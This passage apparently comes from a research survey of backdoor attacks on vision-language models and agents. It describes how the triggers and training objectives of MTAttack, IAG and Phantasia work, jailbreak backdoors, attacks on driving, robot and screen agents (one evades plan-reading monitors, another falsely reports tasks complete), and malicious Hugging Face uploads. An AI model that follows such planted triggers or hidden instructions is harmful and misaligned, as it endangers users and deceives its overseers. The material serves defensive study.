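The attacker in MTAttack has a copy of the vision encoder, which is often public. They can add altered examples to the fine-tuning data but don't control the training. In the main experiments, each trigger makes the model describe a different famous person, such as Joe Biden or Elon Musk, regardless of what the picture shows.

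Simply combining several ordinary backdoors doesn't work well, because the model confuses them. Wang and colleagues tried this on a LLaVA model with four faint wave patterns as triggers. The model produced one of the four targets on 97% of the triggered images, but the right one on only 28%, barely better than choosing among the four at random.

MTAttack avoids the confusion by computing all the triggers together before poisoning any data. Let s(i, k) be the similarity between the vectors of an image with trigger i and the centre of group k. Group 0 contains the clean images, and each other group contains the images with one of the triggers. The attacker adjusts the triggers to increase

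exp(s(i, i)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

This fraction is large when an image with trigger i is close to its own group and far from the others. A second term makes each group more compact. The triggered images only have to form a distinct group, not resemble the target. Fine-tuning then connects that group to whatever text the attacker supplies.

When Wang and colleagues used four targets, three VLMs produced the right one on 95.6% to 99.4% of triggered images across two datasets, and a wrong one on less than 5%. The quality of ordinary captions changed little as they added targets.

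An attacker can reuse triggers because they don't depend on the targets. Wang and colleagues kept the triggers computed for famous people and assigned them new targets, including road signs and website links. In a Qwen2.5-VL model with four targets, the success rate was 96.8% for road signs and 96.1% for website links. The website result adds to the limited evidence on links and suggests that one model can be made to output several different ones.

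This kind of change still requires new altered captions and another round of fine-tuning. Once a model is in use, the attacker can only choose among the targets already planted, and must put the matching trigger in the image.

The high success rates also don't show that several concept substitutions would work in one model. MTAttack replaces the entire caption, so it is closer to a perceptual hijack, which *BackdoorVLM* found much easier to plant than a concept substitution.

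### IAG: naming the target at the time of use

IAG attacks visual grounding, in which the user describes an object and the model returns the coordinates of a box around it. A robot can use the box to find the object it should pick up, and a computer-use agent can use it to find a button.

The attacker needs training control, and trains the VLM together with a second network called a generator. After training, the attacker gives the generator an image I and a description o of any object in it. The generator G returns a faint pattern, which the attacker adds to the image:

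I′ = I + G(I, o)

f(I′, x) ≈ the box around o, whatever the user's question x

In an example from the 2026 conference version of the study, the user asks for the man on the right and the attacker chooses "blue car", so the model returns the location of the car. For the next image, the attacker can type a different description without retraining anything.

The training objective combines the ordinary errors on clean and altered examples with a penalty on visible changes to the image. Li and colleagues argue that the pattern carries information about the description's meaning, so the model can respond to descriptions that never appeared in training.

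An attack succeeds if the model's box and the box around the attacker's object share more than half of the total area they cover. The supplement to the conference version, *IAG* (2026), reports a success rate of 66.9% for an InternVL-2.5 model on RefCOCO, a standard set of photographs with described objects. The model's accuracy on clean images was 89.5%, compared with 90.3% for a model without the backdoor.

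On screenshots, the same type of model located the object the user asked for 75.7% of the time when the image was clean, but an attacker could redirect it only 32.3% of the time. The difficulty of finding small buttons can't fully explain the attack's low success rate, since the backdoored model usually found the button the user wanted on clean screenshots.

Some of the success on photographs may not require a generator either. The researchers adapted three earlier attacks by giving each training target its own fixed trigger. To attack a new object, they used the trigger whose original target was closest in meaning. The best of these attacks reached 47.8% on RefCOCO, and across three datasets the best fixed triggers trailed IAG by 10 to 19 percentage points. Fixed triggers may work on new objects because many descriptions in these datasets are similar, so a trigger for "man" may also work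 for "man on the left".

The supplement also extends IAG to ordinary question answering. The attacker chooses one of 1,000 hateful sentences, and a LLaVA model outputs it whatever the user asks. The success rate was about 95% on two datasets. This attack offers many more targets than MTAttack's four, but training included all 1,000 sentences, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could make the model output a new one.

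IAG is harder to deliver than a fixed trigger because the attacker has to run every image through the generator before the model receives it. Li and colleagues suggest an attacker could do this by altering public web content or intercepting images from a robot's camera.

Someone with that much access might not need a backdoor, since Schlarmann and Hein steered unmodified models with altered photographs. IAG has the advantage of speed because its generator needs only one pass, whereas computing an adversarial image usually takes many rounds of adjustment. In the supplement's timing tests, the backdoored models answered in less than a second with the attack in place.

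### Phantasia: answering a hidden question

A perceptual hijack replaces the user's picture, whereas Phantasia replaces the user's question. With h for the hidden question,

f(T(I), x) ≈ f(I, h)

The answer describes the real picture and changes with it, so the output has no fixed phrase that a filter could search for.

The malicious provider in Tran and Nguyen's study trains two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, and releases only the student. The teacher learns to answer the hidden question about triggered images. The student learns to give the same answers when the user asks something else. It also learns to match the teacher's word probabilities and to rely on the same parts of the image.

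For image captioning, the hidden question asks for an advertising slogan inspired by the scene. The model followed this instruction for 100% of triggered images, but the reported attack success rate was only 20.4% on Flickr8k and 13.0% on Flickr30k. That rate measures how closely each answer resembles a reference answer. Many different slogans can suit one photograph, so a low score doesn't mean the attack failed, and the 100% figure is more informative.

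For question answering, the hidden question is which colours are most prominent. The similarity measure suits this task better because the answers are short and factual. The success rate for the BLIP model was 55.2% on one dataset and 73.1% on another. On the second dataset, it was 68.5% for BLIP-2 and 43.1% for LLaVA.

Phantasia's elaborate training added little in these tests, reaching 73.1% where ordinary fine-tuning on altered answers reached 72.7%. Its advantage was larger for some other hidden questions, up to 22.8 percentage points in captioning. Tran and Nguyen found the largest gain when the hidden question asked for the biggest object in the image. These experiments used equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, so they don't show whether an attacker who could alter only 1% of the data would succeed.

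A wrong answer that reads naturally and describes the right picture is convincing only if it also fits the user's question. A user who asks what breed a dog is will notice if the model replies "green and brown". In the earlier example of the car, the model's wrong answer fits the question because it names the second-closest object instead of the closest.

Tran and Nguyen recommend a hidden question that suits almost any picture and calls for the same type of answer as the user's question. That makes the answers less conspicuous, but the tests don't measure whether people would believe them. The attacker also can't choose what the model says about a particular image. If the hidden question asks for the biggest object and that object is a dog, the model says "dog", even if the attacker wanted "cat".

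## Harmful instructions and harmful actions

An unwanted link or a wrong name does little damage until somebody acts on it. Other payloads are dangerous in themselves, and they differ in who asks for the output and who, or what, acts on it:

- Harmful compliance: someone asks for help that the model should refuse, and the trigger makes the model give it. The person asking usually knows the trigger.
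- Dangerous advice: an ordinary user asks an innocent question and gets an answer that would hurt anyone who followed it.
- Harmful commands: software passes the output to a car, a robot or a computer, which carries it out without a person reading it first.

Researchers have measured harmful compliance directly, though with a crude score. They have also measured harmful commands, but mostly by checking the model's output and rarely by observing what happens on a machine. The risk of dangerous advice is largely inferred from other payloads.

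### Complying with requests the model should refuse

*BackdoorVLM* calls harmful compliance a jailbreak, the usual term for getting around a model's safety training. The researchers used harmful requests from an existing benchmark, each paired with a related picture, to build both the training set and the test set. The table shows how often each model complied when about 1% of the training data was poisoned.

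| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, trigger absent | LLaVA-1.5, trigger present | Qwen2.5-VL, trigger absent | Qwen2.5-VL, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35.6% | – | 7.5% | – |
| Text (three attacks) | 0% | 99.7% to 99.9% | 0% to 1.1% | 99.7% to 100% |
| Text and image together (three attacks) | 0% to 0.3% | 99.9% | 0% to 1.7% | 99.6% to 100% |
| A whole picture (ImgTrojan) | 0% | 99.7% | 0% | 100% |
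| Second picture blended into the image | 0% | 95.4% | 5.6% | 69.0% |
| Small image patch | 26.1% | 32.3% | 15.4% | 37.2% |
| Faint wave pattern over the whole image | 28.2% | 31.0% | 13.3% | 34.6% |

The original LLaVA-1.5 complied with more than a third of the harmful requests. With a text backdoor, it complied with nearly all of them when the trigger was present and none when it was absent. The original Qwen2.5-VL complied with far fewer, but with the text backdoor, it also complied with nearly all of them when the trigger was present.

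The patch and the wave pattern were weak triggers here too, but training Qwen2.5-VL on them made it comply with 13% to 15% of requests that contained no trigger, about twice the original rate. A backdoor that a model only partly learns can therefore weaken its refusals for all users. With 5% of the data poisoned, the patch worked on 97.1% of requests to LLaVA-1.5, and on 99.7% when the researchers also trained the vision encoder.

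ImgTrojan (2024), an early attack with this payload, uses an entire picture as its trigger. *BackdoorVLM* says that in the original version, the picture made the model write out a fixed jailbreak prompt, which then weakened its refusals later in the conversation. The *BackdoorVLM* benchmark skipped this step and trained the models to comply as soon as the picture appeared. The trigger replaces any picture the user might want to ask about, but that hardly matters to someone who only wants an answer to a written request.

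### Why the backdoored model can look safer

Suppose a developer is choosing between the original LLaVA-1.5 and a copy with a text backdoor, and tests both with the same harmful requests. The developer doesn't know the trigger, so the requests don't include it. The copy complies with none of them and the original with 35.6%, which makes the backdoored copy the better choice on this test.

The backdoored model's refusals come from its training data. For the jailbreak payload, the researchers added harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals that explain why the request is unacceptable. Without these examples, the model might have learned to comply with every harmful request. The examples amount to ordinary safety training, which LLaVA-1.5 evidently needed, and a person inspecting the dataset would have no reason to remove them. The poisoned examples are easier to find because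 their answers comply with harmful requests, and a content filter can flag such answers even if the trigger is unknown.

The good behaviour may not extend to every kind of harmful request, since the training and test requests come from the same benchmark.

The success rates also need careful reading, because the researchers scored each reply by its opening words. In the training data, every compliant answer began with the same phrase of agreement and every refusal with the same apology. The researchers scored each reply by checking for those phrases, so one that agreed to help but contained nothing useful would still count as a success. The figures near 100% therefore show that the trigger reliably switches the opening of the reply, but not that dangerous information follows. The opening still matters because a model that has begun by agreeing is likely to continue. The baselines are even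 less precise, because nobody had trained the original models to use either phrase.

How much an attacker gains from a backdoor depends on how well the original model refuses harmful requests. Someone can get a harmful answer from the original LLaVA-1.5 by trying a few requests, so a backdoor saves them little trouble. A backdoor is more useful in a model with strong refusals, where other methods of getting around the safety training may fail.

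### Dangerous advice in answer to an innocent question

When the payload is dangerous advice, the user is the victim and doesn't know that a trigger exists. The earlier example of a model that recommends chocolate for a dog is one such attack.

Much of the evidence for this risk comes from experiments with harmless payloads. If a VLM can learn to add a placeholder phrase or a web address to its answers, it can presumably learn to add a sentence of bad advice. *Hidden Ads* ties its payload to requests for recommendations, when people are most likely to follow what they read. Tran and Nguyen also mention attacks that attach favourable words such as "healthy" to harmful content.

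These results leave open whether a backdoor can produce convincing bad advice, because a fixed sentence suits very few questions. "Chocolate is a good treat" is dangerous advice for someone asking what to feed a dog, but irrelevant to someone asking which lead to buy. Convincing bad advice has to change with the question, and a model's safety training might prevent it, though it wouldn't prevent a placeholder phrase.

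The closest direct evidence comes from research on driving. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, asked a VLM what the safe action was in a street scene. When a chosen object was in view, the backdoored model replied that the safe action was to suddenly accelerate or brake. The rest of the answer could still fit the scene, because the training answers were the original model's replies with only the recommended action changed.

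Ni and colleagues present this attack, BadVLMDriver, as a danger to self-driving cars, but they tested it without a car. They measured whether the model gave dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question, and that advice becomes a command only if software acts on it.

### How text becomes an action

A VLM that writes "go to the door" doesn't move anything. Other software has to read the text and turn it into motion. Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026), in *StepTrigger*, describe the whole chain for a simulated four-legged robot:

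1. Software collects the sensor readings into a prompt, with a map, a list of objects the robot has detected and a set of points it could walk to.
2. The VLM replies in a fixed format that names one target point.
3. A program reads the target from the reply and checks that it is valid.
4. The same program plans a path and sends motion commands, which a separate controller turns into steps.

The other systems in this research turn the model's output into actions in different ways. In the driving designs that Ni and colleagues envision, the VLM makes a broad decision, such as changing lanes, and a conventional planning module, which runs much more often, converts it into control signals. A household agent gets a list of permitted actions in its prompt, and software extracts one of them from the reply. An agent that operates a phone or computer returns an action, such as "click", and screen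 coordinates.

This restricts the attacker, because a robot's payload has to be something that the parser accepts, while a chatbot's can be any text. If the model names an action that isn't on the list, the robot does nothing.

The restriction doesn't make the remaining actions safe, because a validity check normally covers the form of a command and not its purpose. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the software checked every target, but the backdoored robot still headed for a cylinder that stood in for a person, presumably because walking in that direction was valid. A separate safety system could stop such a robot before it hit anyone, and automatic emergency braking might override a VLM's decision to accelerate. The driving experiments stop at the model's text output, so they don't test whether braking would do so.

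### Cars

BadVLMDriver assumes that the attacker supplies the model and controls its training. Ni and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, another open VLM, with five objects as triggers: a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant. They used an image-editing model to add the objects to 1,000 street pictures from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 57% to 90%, depending on the object, the model and the manoeuvre. On the unedited pictures, the false activation rate was at most 3.7%.

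The backdoor also worked on real photographs. Out of 100 pictures of people holding balloons, the backdoored LLaVA model recommended sudden acceleration in 92 (95% confidence interval 85% to 96%). This is the more important result, because the model had learned the trigger from edited pictures and still recognised the real object. The backdoor failed more often in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles. The false activation figures come only from nuScenes, so they don't show how the model would respond to similar photographs of people without balloons.

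The attack depended on including clean copies of the altered pictures in the training data. When Ni and colleagues left these out, the model recommended the dangerous manoeuvre for 96% to 100% of ordinary street scenes, which would have stopped anyone from deploying it in a car.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, combine two triggers: graffiti on a wall in the camera's view and a question in a language other than that of the training questions, such as Chinese instead of English. They tested the 235-million- and 769-million-parameter versions of DriveVLM, a small model that answers questions about traffic. For comparison, they trained models with only one trigger. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) at poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%.

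| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and language | 75%, 85%, 100% | 75%, 95%, 100% |
| Language only | 60%, 95%, 100% | 95%, 90%, 100% |
| Graffiti only | 10%, 15%, 65% | 5%, 10%, 20% |

The abstract reports 90% success at a poisoning rate of 10%, but 90% is the larger model's average over all three rates. At a 10% poisoning rate, the success rate was 100%. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 5%, so each may come from as few as 20 triggered examples. In that case, the confidence interval for the 100% result would start at about 84%.

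The attack depended mostly on the language trigger. On the larger model, the attack success rate averaged 95% with the language trigger alone and 90% with the graffiti added. Wang and colleagues argue that the graffiti reduces false activation. The false activation rate fell from 0.36% to 0.19% on the smaller model, but it was already zero on the larger one. The combined triggers in BackdoorVLM also worked through their text half. If the same is true here, a passenger who asks a question in Chinese could activate the backdoor on a street with no graffiti.

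Wang and colleagues also report that the backdoor improved the models' ordinary answers, which would make the backdoor harder to notice, but their scores are mixed. BLEU, which counts word sequences that match a reference answer, went up at every poisoning rate, while CIDEr and ROUGE-L went down.

As in BadVLMDriver, the tests used recorded pictures and no vehicle. Together, these studies show that a VLM can learn to give a dangerous driving answer in response to a common object or an unexpected language. They don't show what a car would do with that answer, particularly if the next camera frame produced a different one.

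### Robots

*BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) backdoors agents in simulated homes so that they carry out a series of harmful actions, rather than give a single harmful answer. The agents do ordinary chores until a chosen object comes into view, then switch to the attacker's task. In the OmniGibson simulator, the agent picks up a knife and puts it on the sofa. In ALFRED, it picks up a vase and drops it.

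The trigger object looks different from every angle, so ordinary fine-tuning produced a poor backdoor. In one case, the agent acted as if the trigger were present in 81% of the scenarios that didn't contain it. Zhan and colleagues added a second stage of training on pairs of situations that were identical except for the object. The model learned to prefer the attacker's action when the object was there and the normal action when it wasn't.

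| Model | Simulator | Attacker's task completed | User's task completed, no trigger | False activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | OmniGibson | 78% | 18% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | ALFRED | 59% | 34% | 0% |
| InternVL3 | OmniGibson | 74% | 23% | 0% |
| InternVL3 | ALFRED | 81% | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, first stage only | OmniGibson | 32% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, first stage only | ALFRED | 56% | 14% | 20% |

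These agents performed the attacker's task much better than the user's. The backdoor did not cause the low scores on ordinary chores, since the two open models scored about as low after fine-tuning on clean data alone. The attacker's task is easier to learn because, unlike the chores, it is always the same.

Zhan and colleagues backdoored GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which didn't support the second stage for images at the time. The attack was weaker, but it shows that someone can plant a backdoor in a closed model without having its weights.

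Successful attacks took nine steps on average. In OmniGibson, some attacks failed because the agent began the attacker's task but then failed to navigate or to grasp the knife. In most ALFRED failures, the agent didn't react to the vase at all, often because the vase was small or partly hidden.

The trigger in Zhang and colleagues' walking robot is the pattern of pressure on its feet as it crosses a patch of small stones. The VLM receives this pattern as text in its prompt, not as part of the image. In a test on stored sensor data, the planner chose a target near the cylinder standing in for a person in 61 of 80 cases with the trigger, 6 of 80 cases where the robot had only stumbled or bumped into something, and 1 of 80 normal cases. Crossing the patch normally involves several decisions, so the chance that at least one goes wrong could be higher than 61 in 80. Zhang and colleagues then ran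 the full simulation and saw the robot turn towards the cylinder, but they didn't measure how often.

Experiments on physical robots use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are related to vision-language models but output a robot's movements instead of text, so there is no written instruction for a person or a filter to check. *AttackVLA* (2025) presents a backdoor that makes a VLA model carry out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker when a certain object is in view and the user's instruction contains a certain phrase. The researchers tested it in simulation and on real robots. They argue that a backdoor suits this purpose better than an adversarial image, because training can teach the model movements it couldn't perform before.

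*FlowHijack* (2026) also includes tests on a real Franka robot arm. One of its triggers is the state of an object in the scene. The paper reports that VLA models depend mainly on the image and respond only weakly to small changes in wording. The VLMs in BackdoorVLM, by contrast, learned text triggers much more easily than image triggers. The advice to treat text as the stronger trigger may therefore not apply to robots controlled by VLA models.

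### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that operates a phone or computer receives a screenshot and a task, and returns an action, such as a click or typed text. To click on something, the agent has to locate it by visual grounding, the same ability that IAG attacks. *VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plants a simpler backdoor in this ability.

When a small patch of noise is on the screen, the backdoored model outputs the patch's coordinates, whatever the agent is looking for. An attacker could put the patch in a product photograph or a profile picture. In one example, a user wants to search for a laptop on a shopping site, but the agent clicks the button that accepts all cookies because the attacker has put the patch on it.

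In VisualTrap, Ye and colleagues poisoned 10% of the grounding data for two Qwen2-VL models. Both models then gave the patch's location for about 94% to 95% of triggered screenshots, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean ones. IAG's success rate on screenshots was far lower, but VisualTrap's task is easier because the model only has to find the patch.

The backdoor also survived when Ye and colleagues turned the poisoned models into complete agents. After further fine-tuning on clean tasks, the agents clicked on the patch in 73% to 98% of triggered cases, while agents without a backdoor did so in at most 6%. In another design, GPT-4o planned each action and the poisoned model only located the target. This agent clicked on the patch in 82% to 88% of cases on websites but only about 40% on desktop screenshots, which had a much higher resolution. Because the plan in such a system is correct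 and only the click is wrong, a monitor that reads the plan will not detect the attack.

*AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses phone notifications as triggers. Each of several app icons triggers its own action, so a message from one app could make the agent return to the home screen and a message from another could make it click at a fixed position. The attacker supplies the backdoored model beforehand and later only has to send the victim an ordinary message. The agent also uses all ten possible actions in its normal work.

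Across four agents, the attack success rate for three of these actions averaged 90% to 96%. Plain poisoning succeeded less often, at 37% to 82%, apparently because notifications look so alike that the model confuses the icons. Luo and colleagues also tried prompt injection on the agents without a backdoor, and notifications containing written instructions worked only 1% to 3% of the time.

Both studies used recorded screenshots rather than a live device. Even before the attack, the four phone agents completed at most 12% of their test tasks without an error. A more capable agent might be easier or harder to backdoor, but people would trust it with more, so it would have more chances to do damage.

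Researchers have also varied the payload. *IDEA* (2026) lists SlowBA, which makes an agent inefficient without making its actions wrong, and AdapAction, which adapts the harmful action to what is on the screen. *IDEA* also notes that an agent with no backdoor may obey instructions that someone has placed over the screen, so a harmful click doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

### One wrong step in a long task

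A chatbot's wrong answer can end with that answer. An agent works in a loop, in which each action changes the situation and the next picture shows the result. Zhan and colleagues describe their backdoor in terms of the first step, t*, at which the trigger comes into view:

before t*: the agent chooses its actions normally

from t* onwards: the agent follows the attacker's plan

The trigger therefore has to appear only once. Zhan and colleagues' agents receive the current picture and a written record of their earlier actions. When the agent turns towards the sofa, the place where it found the knife may be out of view, but the record still shows that it picked the knife up, which probably helps it continue the attacker's plan.

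*BackdoorAgent* (2026) describes a similar process in software agents that plan, look things up in memory and use tools. The output of one stage becomes part of the input to later stages, so a trigger that gets into a stored note, for example, can influence every later step that uses the note, even if the original source is gone.

A single wrong action can cause harm even if the backdoor never activates again. Suppose someone asks a phone agent to book a train for Friday, and one triggered tap selects Saturday. The agent then enters the passenger's name, pays and confirms. Each of these later actions is correct for the screen it acts on, so a check on any one of them would pass, but the user has the wrong ticket. Some wrong actions can be reversed, but others, such as breaking a vase, cannot.

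In one of Luo and colleagues' scenarios, a notification makes the agent stop work and report that the task is complete. The user may not find out until much later that it was left unfinished. This was one of the most reliable payloads, with an attack success rate of 95% to 97%.

Long tasks also create a problem for the attacker, because false activations add up. Zhang and colleagues' planner made the attacker's choice in 1 of 80 normal cases, or 1.25%. If each decision carried that risk independently, the robot would turn towards a person at least once in 50 normal decisions with a probability of

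1 − 0.9875⁵⁰ ≈ 47%

The estimate is rough because it rests on one false activation. But a rate that looks negligible in a test of single decisions could still lead the owner to notice the fault within the first few hours of use.

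## Which deployments are exposed

The same backdoored model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. A model that adds an advertisement to questions about food does nothing in an app that reads X-rays, and a model that writes "accelerate" is only dangerous if a car obeys it. Four questions largely decide how exposed a deployment is:

- Where did the weights, the training data and the prompt come from?
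- Does the trigger occur in users' own images, or can outsiders put it in front of the model?
- Does a person read the output or click on it, or does software fetch or execute it?
- What checks the output first?

The earlier estimate of visits to a malicious link can be extended to cover all four:

expected harmful events = P × N × q × ASR × (1 − b) × c

P is the probability that the model has the backdoor, and b is the share of payloads that a check blocks. N is still the number of inputs, and q is still the share that contain the trigger, but c now covers any action on the output, not only clicks. Because the factors multiply, one factor close to zero is enough to protect a deployment. Nobody has a good estimate of P, so the formula is more useful for comparing deployments than for predicting losses.

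The harm from a malicious output can depend heavily on how software handles it, because some software acts without waiting for a click. Security Affairs' *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* describes a demonstration in which a user asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to summarise a web page, and hidden instructions on the page made it leak the user's chat data without a click. The demonstration used prompt injection, but a backdoored model with the same tools wouldn't need a click either.

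Whether a model's command runs also depends on the surrounding software. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that an agent's software may reject a correctly formatted request to use a tool, ask for permission or run it.

### Closed models and open checkpoints

Anyone can download an open checkpoint, fine-tune it and upload it again, so an attacker can upload a backdoored version. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send images and receive text through an API. To backdoor a closed model from outside, an attacker has to poison web documents that the provider may train on, a route that *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes, or use a fine-tuning service like the one used to backdoor GPT-4o.

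Fewer people can tamper with a closed model than with an open one, but customers have to trust the provider. They can't compare the weights with a trusted copy or run tools that need the model's files, such as the backdoor scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). A backdoor in a popular closed model would reach every customer at once, though the provider could also remove it for all of them by replacing the model.

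One person may fine-tune an open checkpoint, another may convert it to a smaller format, and a third may build an app on it. Any of them could add a backdoor, and the change can be tiny. In 332 seconds, Tanveer made Phi-2, a text model, output a short marker in response to a trigger by changing about 0.0002% of its 2.8 billion parameters, or roughly 5,600.

Many developers check a download against its checksum, a short code computed from the file. A match proves that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the model behaves well. If the publisher is the attacker, the backdoored file will pass this check.

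Some products combine a closed model with a system prompt written by a stranger. These products can be exposed even if the model comes from a reputable provider. Yao and colleagues tested only three models, but those that followed instructions better also followed malicious ones better. One small model followed the attacker's instructions so poorly that it sometimes showed them to the user word for word. The leading closed models follow instructions well, so this kind of failure is unlikely to protect their users.

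### What attackers have uploaded so far

Microsoft distinguishes tampering with a model's code from poisoning its weights. Code hidden in a model file is ordinary malware, and it may run as soon as someone loads the file. Poisoning the weights creates a learned backdoor, which runs no code of its own. Almost all the documented incidents on model-sharing sites involve hidden code.

Developers who treat popularity as a sign of safety can end up choosing a malicious model. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI release reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the attacker copied the original description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script, which installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under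 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns and appeared automatically generated.

Other fakes contained no working model. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) reports on counterfeit Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency on their victims' computers. One of the most popular had no neural network. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) relays the security company JFrog's finding that a fake Llama model was a credential-stealing program, which an AI agent had built. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's machine and published the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

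The incident that most resembles a backdoor became public in November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The number of victims may be lower, since one person can download a model several times. Two attackers were responsible, and both used the chat template that comes with a model.

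One attacker hid a Windows remote-access program at the end of two model files, in a part that the loading software ignores. Days later, the attacker changed the models' templates so that the models began every answer with a command for the user to run. The command extracts the hidden program from the model file and starts it. A developer who inspected the templates on the day of the upload would have found nothing wrong with them.

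When the user's message contains a certain phrase, the other attacker's template inserts a false system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had tested the same method in the laboratory. From the outside, the attack looks just like a backdoored model that outputs a harmful command when it receives a trigger, but neither campaign changed the models' weights, so the models had not been trained to behave this way.

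Learned backdoors appear mainly in demonstrations. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites PoisonGPT, a text model that gave false information but otherwise looked like the real one, as proof that such attacks have happened "in the wild". However, PoisonGPT's makers put it on a public site to show that such an attack was possible. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) describe well-documented real cases of dataset poisoning as rare. They present one of their own, but The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* notes disagreement about how to classify it.

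An attacker can sometimes distribute a model under a real name that software already uses. On Hugging Face, software finds a model by its account name and model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted account and upload a new model under the old address. If the original owner had moved the model to another account before deleting the old one, the old address would still have worked through a redirect, so nobody would have had a reason to update it. Registering the old name breaks the redirect, and the same software then downloads the attacker's model without interruption.

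Saraf and Balassiano uploaded models containing hidden code under abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered. The code gave them access to the environments where the two platforms ran the models. They later removed it, and Google now scans daily for abandoned models and blocks them. They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. An attacker could deliver a backdoored VLM the same way, and a malware scanner would not detect the backdoor.

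A break-in at the model-sharing site could be worse, because an intruder able to replace files might alter a model that people already trust. Hugging Face confirmed in July 2026 that it had been hit by an attack powered by an AI agent (Fadilpašić, 2026, *This one was different from anything we had handled before*).

None of these reports describes a VLM with a learned backdoor in real use, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. Düzgün's scan looked for altered templates and hidden bytes, so a model trained to print the same command would have passed. Victims may also mistake a stray advertisement or a false description for an ordinary model error, so they are less likely to report one than a stolen password.

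The lack of cases may simply be because ordinary malware is easier for attackers to use. A program that steals passwords requires no training and works the first time someone runs it, while a link backdoor works only if people adopt the model, supply the trigger and open the link. For now, anyone who downloads a model from a stranger is probably at greater risk from the code than from the weights. That could change if model-sharing sites get better at finding malware.

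### Seven uses compared

The table applies the questions to seven uses of VLMs. The payloads and weak points it lists are judgements based on the experiments described earlier, not records of attacks.

| Use | Who supplies the trigger | Likeliest payload | What happens to the output | Weakest link in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and dining assistants | Users, with ordinary photographs | An advertisement or link | Users read it, and some click | Reaching the model of a large shop |
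| Image description for blind users | Users, with whatever is in front of the camera | A wrong name, or something left out | The user acts on it | Swapping one concept reliably |
| Customer support with uploaded photos | Customers, including the attacker | A link to a false login page, or an approved refund | A customer clicks, or software pays | Few addresses belong in a support reply |
| Medical image assistants | Patients, without knowing it | A missed or invented finding | A clinician reads it | The clinician also has the image |
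| Browser and screen agents | Outsiders, through pages and messages | A wrong click or command | Software executes it | Limits on what the agent may do alone |
| Vehicles | Anyone who brings an object to the road | A wrong manoeuvre | Software may execute it | Separate planning and braking systems |
| Robots | Anyone who puts an object in the room | A harmful movement | Software executes it | The robot's own clumsiness |

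Yao and colleagues name two shopping assistants, Amazon's Rufus and the one in Alibaba's Taobao, which uses Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen models. Both companies train their own models, so an outsider would need access to their data or staff to plant a backdoor. A small recipe or fashion app built on a downloaded checkpoint is much easier to attack. In either case, a malicious link would look normal among the suggestions, because people expect a shopping assistant to recommend things.

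Be My Eyes, an app for blind and partially sighted people, uses an OpenAI model to describe photographs. A blind user may have nothing to compare the description with. Tran and Nguyen warn that malicious output can pass for a harmless hallucination, and this is especially likely for these users. An omission may be harder to notice than a false name. For example, a description of a pavement that leaves out an open manhole sounds normal. The attack by Shen and colleagues that stops a model from recognising something would therefore suit an attacker better here than one that makes the model name a specific wrong object. Because the app depends on a closed model, the attacker would first have to compromise the provider.

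A backdoor in a customer support assistant could harm either customers or the company. A customer who uploads a picture of a damaged parcel might receive a link to a fake login page. A dishonest customer might upload a picture with a secret patch that triggers the backdoor and makes the assistant approve a refund. The refund attack makes sense only if software issues refunds automatically based on the model's output, and even then it's easier to send a faked photograph of a broken vase than to plant a backdoor.

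In May 2025, Google released MedGemma, an open VLM for medical text and images, for developers to adapt. Clinics may end up using a copy that a third party has fine-tuned. Saraf and Balassiano illustrate their attack with an imaginary dental imaging model. An attacker takes over the model's address, and diagnostic software then downloads the attacker's version. The trigger would probably be either something that already appears in some scans, such as an implant, or image noise like the trigger in Tran and Nguyen's attack. It isn't clear who would benefit from a missed cavity. The attacks in this literature also mostly use everyday photographs, so their success rates may not carry over to X-rays.

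Screen agents look more exposed than any other use in the table. An outsider can put a trigger in front of one by buying an advertisement, posting a picture or sending a message, and software then carries out the model's output. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, worked from screenshots of a web browser. ByteDance's UI-TARS, released the same month, does similar work, but anyone can download its weights. It builds on Qwen2-VL, the model family in which Ye and colleagues planted their screen-agent backdoor. The agent's permissions limit the attacker most. If the agent has to ask before it pays or installs anything, a wrong click often only wastes the user's time.

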